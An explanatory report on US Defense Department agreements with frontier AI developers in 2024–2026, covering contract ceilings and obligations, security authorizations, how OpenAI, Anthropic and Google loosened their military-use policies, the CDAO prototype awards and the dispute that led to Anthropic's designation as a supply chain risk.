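# Defense Department contracts with frontier AI developers, 2024 and 2025

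## The buyers, the developers and the terms of federal purchasing

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four American companies known as frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each agreement let the department spend up to $200 million on military uses of a company's models. The companies also built versions of their models for government customers and, from August 2025, offered them to federal agencies for about a dollar. Within months, the department and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, and in early 2026 the government barred the company's products. Two lawsuits followed, and both were still unresolved in autumn 2026.

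"The Pentagon contracts" is the usual shorthand for several separate things: permission to sell to the government, a contract, a product, a price and a list of forbidden uses. A developer can have one without the others. Anthropic, for instance, had users in defense and intelligence agencies in 2024, before it had any agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. Each can affect a developer's incentives differently, and most involve terms that federal buyers assume people know.

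### Two buyers

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, is the Defense Department's central office for data and AI. It began work in February 2022, when the department merged its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, with several data and software teams. Its head at first reported to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025, a month after the awards to the four developers, the department placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael negotiated with Anthropic over permitted uses the following winter.

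The office commissions new work and also distributes existing models. In its July 2025 announcement, which appears in full in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the office said the four awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", meaning software in which a model carries out a task of several steps with the help of other programs. It also listed where military staff could already use commercial models. Combatant commands and the Joint Staff had access through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. The rest of the department had access through its data platforms, including Advana, for analytics, and the Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting. Staff using these tools may never deal with the model's developer.

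Congress created the General Services Administration (GSA), an agency outside the Defense Department, in 1949 to manage federal buildings and buy common goods and services for the whole government. Its contracting officers negotiate prices and standard terms with suppliers, and each agency then decides whether to place an order. The dollar offers came about this way, under a GSA programme called OneGov. The GSA negotiates for finished products that agencies as different as a tax office and a weather service might want, while the CDAO pays companies to adapt models to military tasks and test them. A GSA deal reaches far more potential users than a CDAO contract.

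Defense contractors also build developers' models into products they sell to the government, or use the models to make those products, without directly involving either office. The military may therefore use a developer's model, and the developer may earn some income from it, without the developer having a federal contract of its own.

### Four developers and what they sell

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and sells the GPT models behind it. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Romanian daily Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Google makes the Gemini models and runs one of the large cloud services where agencies keep their data. xAI, which Elon Musk started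 in 2023, makes the Grok models.

The four developers that received awards are rivals, but they are not entirely separate. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that when Anthropic sued in March 2026, it had to disclose Amazon's cloud company and Google as affiliates.

The four developers normally sell access to their models rather than the models themselves. A customer's program sends a request to the servers that hold the model and receives an answer. The price usually depends on the amount of text or the number of users. Developers seldom hand over the weights of their best models, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, retrain it and remove its refusals. For government work, the servers may be in a part of a commercial cloud reserved for government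 customers or on a classified network, and a partner company often runs them.

A licence gives the customer the right to use the model. A usage policy, which the customer accepts as part of the contract, lists what the customer may not do with it. When the military uses the model through a partner's platform, the partner, rather than the military, agrees to the policy.

Anthropic's usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" on the Defense Department's work with Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy and does not directly see how the department uses the model. On the commercial version of Claude, however, the court set out as undisputed fact that the policy is one of three layers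 of protection. Training makes the model more likely to follow human intentions, and automatic safeguards monitor for harmful activity while the model is running and can sometimes intervene.

Like any other party to a contract, a developer in that position can complain, renegotiate, decline to renew or go to court over a breach, but it has to find out about the breach first. The wording of the usage policy therefore matters a great deal, because the developer has little other control over what the customer does once the model is in place. The policy is also a poor guide to what a model will refuse to do, which depends on its training and the safeguards in that version. The court considered only Anthropic's arrangements, and OpenAI, Google and xAI negotiated their own.

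### Ceiling, obligation and payment

Press reports of a "$200 million contract" nearly always give the ceiling, the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government does not have to spend that much. An obligation is the smaller sum the government has legally committed and will owe if the supplier does the work. Officials may obligate only money that Congress has provided. The government pays after the supplier has delivered something and sent an invoice.

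Suppose the department signs an agreement with a ceiling of $100 million and, at signing, obligates $6 million for a first project. The company does part of the work and bills $4 million, which the government pays. If the department then loses interest, it can cancel the rest of the project and take back whatever part of the remaining $2 million the company has not already earned. The department never owed the other $94 million because it had not obligated that money.

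The gap between contract ceilings and actual spending matters for any argument about dependence. The four 2025 awards have combined ceilings of $800 million, which is the most the government could spend under them, not a record of what it spent. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so even full use of its ceiling would have averaged $100 million a year. A company may still value a large ceiling because other agencies can see that the Pentagon found the supplier acceptable, and because it leaves room for bigger orders later without a new competition.

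Outsiders can check obligations more often than other figures because public federal databases record them, but obligations don't show all the money that goes to developers. When an agency pays a cloud company or a defense contractor for a product that contains a developer's model, the payment is recorded under the intermediary's name, and the two firms keep the developer's share private.

### Permission to handle sensitive data

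Before a model can process government data, the service hosting it must pass a security review, and the depth of the review depends on the data. Civilian agencies use FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, a GSA-run scheme that began in 2011. An assessor checks a cloud service against a common list of security measures, and other agencies can then reuse the result. FedRAMP has three main grades, based on how much harm the loss or corruption of the data could do: Low for limited harm, Moderate for serious harm, and High for severe or catastrophic harm, as with police and emergency services records.

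The Defense Department adds its own scale, the Impact Levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which the law requires agencies to protect, such as export-controlled technical data or medical files. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that category and unclassified systems used for national security. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. There is no Level 1 or 3 because the department merged them into neighbouring levels. Top Secret material falls outside the scale and has separate rules.

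In June 2025 the GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels on both scales for unclassified information. An authorization covers a service as hosted by a particular provider, so a model authorized on one company's cloud may not be authorized on another's. A developer can therefore reach government users early by placing its model on a partner's platform that has already passed the review.

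A facility clearance is a finding that a company, rather than a particular service, may hold and work with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, makes this finding after examining the company's ownership, foreign ties and senior managers. A company cannot apply on its own and needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. Employees also need personal clearances. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

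These gates test whether data will be safe and whether a company can keep secrets. They do not test whether a model gives accurate answers or behaves well in a military setting, so a high grade is no evidence on either point. They also take time and money to pass before the first order arrives, so a competitor that starts later has to wait. A developer that has spent a year and a half on vetting has some reason to want a return on it even before it has a contract, though nothing about the gates shows how strong that incentive is.

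### One department, two names

On 5 September 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14347, which lets the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a second title. A 1949 statute set the legal name, and only Congress can change it. Officials adopted the new name at once, and courts have often followed the parties in using it, but much of the press still writes "Defense Department" or "the Pentagon". A July 2025 agreement with the Department of Defense and a March 2026 lawsuit against the Department of War therefore concern the same institution.

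### Timeline

The later entries concern a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems and contracts. The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. After a three-judge panel ruled against it, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The latest filing is the government's reply, which Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

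| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. |
| February 2025 | Google removes the pledge not to pursue AI for weapons from its AI principles. |
| March 2025 | The Defense Department begins using Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers. |
| June 2025 | The CDAO signs its agreement with OpenAI. |
| 14 July 2025 | The CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. |
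| August 2025 | Anthropic and the GSA announce an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. |
| 5 September 2025 | President Trump signs the order on the name "Department of War". |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into the department's contracts for AI services. |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation. |
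| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic sues in a federal court in California and in the D.C. Circuit. |
| 27 August 2026 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most claims and sets aside one designation. |
| 25 September 2026 | A D.C. Circuit panel upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| 18 November 2026 | The government asks the full D.C. Circuit to refuse the rehearing that Anthropic requested on 13 October. |

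## How developers opened their models to military customers, 2024 to early 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the four developers that signed with the CDAO in 2025, had earlier published rules against some or all military uses of their technology. Each loosened its rules between January 2024 and February 2025, before the CDAO had signed an agreement with any of them. Google's rules were the oldest and came out of a dispute over a military contract the company already held.

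### Google after Project Maven

Google had built AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that later gave rise to the Maven Smart System. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai in April 2018 to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai set out the company's AI principles, as the Associated Press reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

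In the principles, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", or for anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, but allowed risky work if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

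The document containing Google's weapons pledge also said the company would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the pledge covered Maven. Software that labels objects in drone video is not a weapon, but officers can use its output to choose targets, and Google did not say whether that would count as directly facilitating injury. Unlike the usage policies that OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote, the pledge bound Google's own engineers rather than its customers.

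### OpenAI's ban and the Anduril partnership

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In a rewritten policy published that day, OpenAI told customers not to "harm yourself or others", gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, and left out "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

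OpenAI's old wording left military customers no obvious way to use the model for any task. The new wording let them use it to write code, process procurement orders or summarise reports, as long as they did not use it to develop weapons or hurt anyone. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the bans on weapons, injury and destruction of property applied to the military too. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

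Felix at first said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer and easier to apply. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, citing a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In a fuller version of the statement published by Army Technology, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that "it was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old ban.

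Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, replied that the company had put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much weapons development is lawful and that language models make errors that could kill civilians in war. Her objection applies better to military work other than weapons, since the new policy still forbade customers to develop or use weapons, even lawfully. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, made an objection that is harder to answer. She said the new wording could leave OpenAI room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous for a company to do this and claim no part in weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

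In November 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that most commercial AI products were not yet mature enough to meet the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI.

The old ban may have had little practical effect. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and the outlet's review of custom ChatGPT bots suggested that American military staff were already using them for paperwork. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and a large defense contractor, also resold OpenAI's tools. Deleting the ban may therefore have brought the written policy closer to existing practice and removed a reason for cautious military buyers to stay away.

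Nine months later, on 24 October 2024, President Biden issued the first National Security Memorandum on AI, a presidential directive to the agencies that handle defense, intelligence and foreign affairs. He encouraged them to adopt AI systems to keep an edge over foreign adversaries, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* (2024), a copy of an article from The Hill. Among other limits, an accompanying framework required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact uses and barred them from removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The instructions bound agencies, not developers, and did not require anyone to buy a particular company's models.

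OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum the same day and argued that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". It said its product policy and national security teams led a formal review of every proposed national security use. The current and possible uses it listed were mild: helping defenders protect networks, cutting paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory, logistics, translation, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. OpenAI repeated that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

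Six weeks later, on 4 December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense. The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and its Lattice software in systems that "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". OpenAI would train its models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

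OpenAI and Anduril justified the project as defensive. Their joint release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (ASDNews, 2024), said it would protect American and allied military personnel from attacks by drones and other aerial devices. But the release also described threats from "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with people in them. Some OpenAI employees asked how the company would prevent its technology from being used against such aircraft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*.

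Work with a defensive purpose could still have violated the ban on developing weapons, because an interceptor that destroys drones is itself a weapon. Whether it did depends largely on how close the model comes to the decision to fire, and "respond" could mean anything from alerting an operator to guiding the interceptor.

OpenAI later dropped the idea that defense and offense should have different rules. In July 2026 it announced a new approach in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), and the accompanying principles did not rule out offensive or defensive military operations as a category. OpenAI reasoned that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on purpose and context. It still refused to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. Two and a half years earlier, the company had listed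 "military and warfare" as a forbidden use.

### Anthropic's exceptions and the Palantir partnership

Anthropic kept its general prohibitions and wrote exceptions to them for particular customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from designing, marketing, helping to distribute or "utilizing" weapons. It also barred "battlefield management applications", which it listed among forms of covert tracking and surveillance. From June 2024, a revised policy barred producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons, but no longer mentioned using them. This omission probably matters little, because Anthropic wrote soon afterwards that its restrictions on "the design or use of weapons" remained. The ban on battlefield management applications also remained.

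The larger change came in mid-2024, when Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that Claude was available to US intelligence agencies through an Amazon Web Services marketplace and to other government users through Amazon's government cloud. It also said it had written contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding human traffickers, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic still prohibited its use for disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations, and limited the exceptions to models at the second level of its own scale for dangerous capabilities.

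It is unclear when Anthropic's general policy first allowed for such contracts. One archived copy of its *Usage Policy* (2024) has a paragraph that lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Another archived copy lacks the paragraph, but both give 6 June 2024 as the effective date, so the date does not show when the text changed. Anthropic's summary that May of the coming revisions, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), does not mention government exceptions.

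The case-by-case approach let Anthropic refuse an agency it distrusted while keeping a strict rule for everyone else. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers: whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces.

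Outsiders, however, cannot see what permissions a given agency has obtained. Anthropic's public page, in a version dated March 2026, gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of a permitted use and says the ban on malicious cyber operations remains. Yet according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the policy for the Defense Department's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two are consistent if Anthropic does not regard lawful military hacking as malicious, but readers could not have worked out the contract's terms from the public page. The court also found that the department's version of the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

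In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, already had a large government business. Its platform ran in an environment accredited for Impact Level 6, so agencies could use Claude with classified data. The companies said Claude would process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on Claude and Palantir's software to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. A vendor's account of an insurance task gives little idea of how well the model would handle intelligence work, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed for much longer.

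The mid-2024 terms, including their restriction on weapons, also covered the Palantir work. The partnership expanded agencies' access to the models because Palantir had already passed the security reviews and the agencies already had its software.

At about the same time, Meta, which is outside the group of four, also opened its Llama models to defense contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes. Scale AI, a Meta partner, adapted Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a model that could help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities.

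### Google drops its pledges

Google's four pledges were still online on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). On 4 February the company replaced them with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (quoted in *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

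The phrase about international law was also in the 2018 text, where it defined things Google would not build. A critic could have pointed to a product and said that it broke that promise. The new text drops the separate lines on weapons and surveillance, and lists international law as one of several aims that oversight should serve, alongside what the user wants. Because Google can weigh these aims against each other, it is much harder to show that it has failed to meet this one.

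Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025). They believed that democracies should lead in AI, guided by "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They also believed that companies and governments that share those values should work together to build AI that "supports national security". OpenAI had used almost the same words in October 2024, with "fairness" in place of "equality".

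The argument is a reasonable case for working with democratic governments but a poor guide to which work to accept. Google could have helped the United States lead in AI under its 2018 rules, which allowed work on cybersecurity and much else, and it is not clear from the argument why Google had to drop the pledge on surveillance in particular. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), the American privacy group EPIC criticised the new language as vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance.

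There was also a simpler, commercial argument for Google to supply the military. By February 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all supplying the defense market or preparing to, so Google would have lost business by refusing, and the military would still have had access to capable models. The weakness of this argument is that every company can use it, and each one that does strengthens the case for the next.

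xAI does not fit into this sequence, because the company is not known to have made a pledge of this kind and then withdrawn it. That is an absence of evidence about its early terms, so xAI can't serve as a test of whether companies loosened their rules to win contracts.

### What the order of events shows about causes

The three companies changed their rules between five and seventeen months before the CDAO agreements, so the agreements could have caused the changes only if the companies were already hoping to win them. But each company already had some government work, or a route to it, when it changed its rules.

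| Change | Government work at the time | Gap before the company's CDAO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024 | Cybersecurity tools with DARPA | 17 months |
| Anthropic writes exceptions for agencies, mid-2024 | Claude on Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies | About a year |
| Google removes its four pledges, February 2025 | Military work outside weapons, which it had kept open in 2018 | 5 months |

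OpenAI's own statements provide evidence that expected military work mattered to its policy change. Felix said the aim was to allow discussions about national security uses, and the company named an existing defense project that the old wording might have forbidden. These statements indicate that OpenAI wanted military customers, but not how much money it hoped to make from them. Within a week of the news, Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open a lucrative market.

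Anthropic's case is similar. It announced the exceptions and the sales channel in the same post and described both as adapting to government users' needs. The intended customers were the intelligence agencies, which could not have been sure that the policy allowed some of their ordinary work without the exceptions.

Google's motive is less clear. Its old principles did not stop it from selling to the military, and the 2025 award was for agentic workflows, many of which the weapons pledge would not have prohibited. The dates are consistent with several explanations. The company may have wanted to compete for work closer to combat. It may also have been responding to the change of government, since it acted fifteen days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, or it may simply have been giving up a promise that its competitors did not share.

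Developers had begun opening their models to military customers before Biden issued the October 2024 memorandum. OpenAI had deleted its ban nine months earlier, and Anthropic had written its exceptions that summer. Claude was running on Palantir's platform by early November, so the companies had almost certainly begun that work before the directive. The memorandum could still have encouraged the Anduril partnership and Google's decision, and it gave OpenAI an occasion to make its case in public.

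Military money does not always lead a company to loosen its rules. In 2018 Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract and tightened its rules because its employees objected. The prospect of government customers also did not determine how far a company would relax its rules. Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024 under terms that still forbade weapons work, so Anthropic had not needed to match OpenAI's changes to gain those customers.

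## The Chief Digital and AI Office agreements of June and July 2025

By spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all changed their rules in ways that allowed for military customers, and the CDAO was looking for developers to work with. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June and announced three more on 14 July. All four had the same contract form and a $200 million ceiling, and the department obligated $1,999,998 on each at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. The contract form lets the department go from a small trial to a large purchase without a new competition.

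### From Task Force Lima to a call for pitches

The CDAO had spent almost 18 months studying generative AI through a group called Task Force Lima. The group endorsed the technology in December 2024, with extensive technical guardrails and precautions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. The Marine Corps was less confident and had told its staff that autumn to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

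Also in December 2024, the CDAO set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to bring newer AI tools into use faster. The cell divided its work into two groups, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. "Warfighting" covered command and control, planning, logistics, intelligence, cyber and information operations, decision aids, drones and other autonomous systems, and weapons development and testing. "Enterprise management" covered the work of any large organisation, such as finance, personnel, supply chains, health care records, legal compliance, procurement, software development and cybersecurity.

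In spring 2025 the CDAO issued a call to industry, *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, inviting companies to submit five-minute video pitches from 1 May. The office wanted general-purpose platforms, applications for particular missions, supporting tools such as tests and safeguards, and specialised computing. Companies that already had a suitable pitch on file did not need to send another. The office also said it might prefer products already running on government networks, which favoured companies that had gained early access to them. It expected to award about $50 million through the call in fiscal year 2025, across several contracts.

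The four agreements probably resulted from this call, although no official document is known to connect them. The dates fit, both the call and the agreements divided the work into warfighting and enterprise, and federal records list each agreement as the result of a "program solicitation". The sums fit less well, since the combined ceilings were sixteen times the $50 million the office expected to award that year, while the obligations at signing were just under $8 million. The link to the Rapid Capabilities Cell is weaker still. The same office ran the cell and signed the agreements, and it described both in the same terms, but its July announcement did not mention the cell.

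### How a prototype agreement works

Federal agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that governs how they advertise, judge, price and manage contracts. Other transaction agreements fall outside most of it. The name comes from the law, which allows certain agencies to enter into transactions "other than" contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. These agreements are still legally binding, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* notes in its account of Anthropic's award.

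Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, lets the Defense Department use this form of agreement for prototypes. The definition of a prototype includes a proof of concept for a business process and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Adapting an existing chatbot to handle the Pentagon's purchasing records could therefore qualify.

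**Solicitation.** On the marketplace that hosted the frontier AI call, the CDAO describes a broad problem and companies propose their own solutions, whereas in an ordinary competition they bid to meet an agency's detailed requirement. Section 4022 requires competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", and the CDAO treats this requirement as fairly easy to meet. The office's overview of its buying methods describes the videos in the marketplace as "post-competition, readily-awardable", meaning that once assessors have accepted a company's video, the CDAO treats the competition as over and can negotiate with that company alone.

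The department may use this type of agreement only if a project meets one of four conditions: a "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part; every significant participant is a small business or nontraditional contractor; outside money covers at least a third of the cost; or a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify it. Federal records list all four 2025 agreements under nontraditional participation and report no outside funding. "Nontraditional" is mainly an accounting term for a company that has not done defense work under the government's full cost accounting standards in at least a year. A company as large as Google can therefore qualify, although the provision was meant to attract newcomers.

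If the department expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, including all options, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must link the use of this form to critical national security objectives, and the department must give Congress's defense committees 30 days' notice. None of the four agreements required this notice, because each is a separate transaction with a separate company and only their combined ceilings exceed $500 million.

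The four agreements would reach their ceilings only if the CDAO exercised every option, which it had not promised to do, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. An option lets the government order more work on terms already agreed.

After a company successfully completes a prototype, the department can give it a production contract without inviting other bids, provided it chose the company competitively for the prototype. This applies even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. If the contract will cost more than $100 million, one of a short list of officials must find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify the congressional defense committees when the department awards it. These officials include the under secretary for research and engineering, who has overseen the CDAO since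 August 2025.

The department used this route for another company on the day it announced OpenAI's agreement. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an award of up to $96 million to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy did not seek other bids, citing the exception for production that follows a prototype. It immediately obligated $30 million, about fifteen times what OpenAI received.

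The first $2 million attracts a developer less than the chance of a production contract that its rivals cannot bid for. The department decides whether the prototype succeeded, which gives the developer a reason to keep its customer satisfied during the trial, well before much money has changed hands. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

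### Which rules drop away

A company with an other transaction agreement avoids several duties that can come with an ordinary defense contract. The records for the 2025 agreements list each as exempt from cost accounting standards, which set how a contractor tracks and divides its costs, and as needing no plan for subcontracting to small businesses. The standard clauses on who owns inventions and data do not apply automatically, so the government and the company negotiate those terms. All four agreements are for a "fixed amount", so the government pays agreed sums instead of reimbursing the company's costs.

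Losing bidders also have less recourse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, hears complaints about ordinary contract awards. For other transactions, it generally considers only whether the agency was entitled to use that kind of agreement, not whether the agency picked the right company.

Federal procurement ethics rules still apply, and an agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the head of the GAO examine the company's records. The four agreements would seem to exceed that threshold because each has a $200 million ceiling, although the department had committed only $2 million to each. Some companies with no recent history of government audits are exempt, and the contracting office can waive the requirement if it tells Congress why.

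Many of these rules also don't apply when agencies buy standard commercial products, so the difference from ordinary purchasing is smaller than it looks. A prototype agreement matters most when the department wants something that isn't for sale yet, such as a model adapted to its own data, or when it wants to keep the option of moving to production.

### The four awards and their money

The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) records the three July awards in nearly the same words the department used for OpenAI's award in June. It lists the third company, xAI, only as AIQ Phase LLC, which xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* identifies as the legal entity that does business as xAI.

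| Company | Agreement number | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Later changes | End date on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | Value raised by $1 and end date moved back a year, by 31 March 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | None by 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | None by 15 August 2025; apparently cancelled in February 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
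| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | None by 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |

The later figures for OpenAI come from *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* on HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records. By the end of March 2026, nine months into the agreement, the department had given OpenAI another year, but the recorded obligation had grown by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. The reason for the extra dollar is not public.

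The extension of OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of how the work was going. The department's notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four awards, but within about a month of signing, the records for the other three companies showed an end date of July 2027. Anthropic also described its agreement as having a two-year term from the start. The change may simply have given OpenAI the same term as the others.

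HigherGov's record also lists the agreement's total value, including anything the department might still add, as $1,999,999. The $200 million figure comes from the department's announcement. If the CDAO had written the other $198 million into the agreement as priced options, HigherGov's total would normally include it. The $198 million therefore looks more like room for projects not yet defined, though only the text of the agreement could settle the question.

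Much less is known about the money that went to the other three companies. HigherGov's records for Google (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*), Anthropic and xAI date from 15 August 2025, a month after the awards. That is too early to show a second project, an extension or the end of Anthropic's agreement, which came amid what Fortune (2026) called the "apparent cancellation" of the company's federal contracts. OpenAI's record can't be used to estimate the amounts for the others, since the department may have used the companies to very different degrees. Public records also wouldn't show classified spending.

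When the first award was announced, Breaking Defense compared it favorably with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often have huge headline values, run for many years and guarantee only a small share of the money. OpenAI's project was due to finish in about a year. But the guaranteed share was only 1%, and the schedule later grew to two years, so in hindsight the award looks much more like those other contracts.

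Both OpenAI and the CDAO had reasons to advertise the contract's ceiling, even before anyone had spent any of it. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, told DefenseScoop that the ceiling reflected the department's trust in the company. The CDAO had vacancies in key posts after the change of administration and faced rumours that the department might cut it or merge it with other offices, so managing a large contract with a famous company strengthened its position.

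### Warfighting, or paperwork?

The department and the developers described the work differently. In its notice of OpenAI's award, the department said the company would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". An unnamed CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the office needed talent from companies like OpenAI to build the agentic workflows "needed to increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies".

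In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) described only the enterprise half of the agreement and did not mention warfighting or lethality. It said it would help the department improve its administrative operations, and gave three examples: how service members and their families get health care, how staff examine data on programmes and acquisitions, and "proactive cyber defense". These fit under the health care information, procurement and cybersecurity headings on the Rapid Capabilities Cell's enterprise list.

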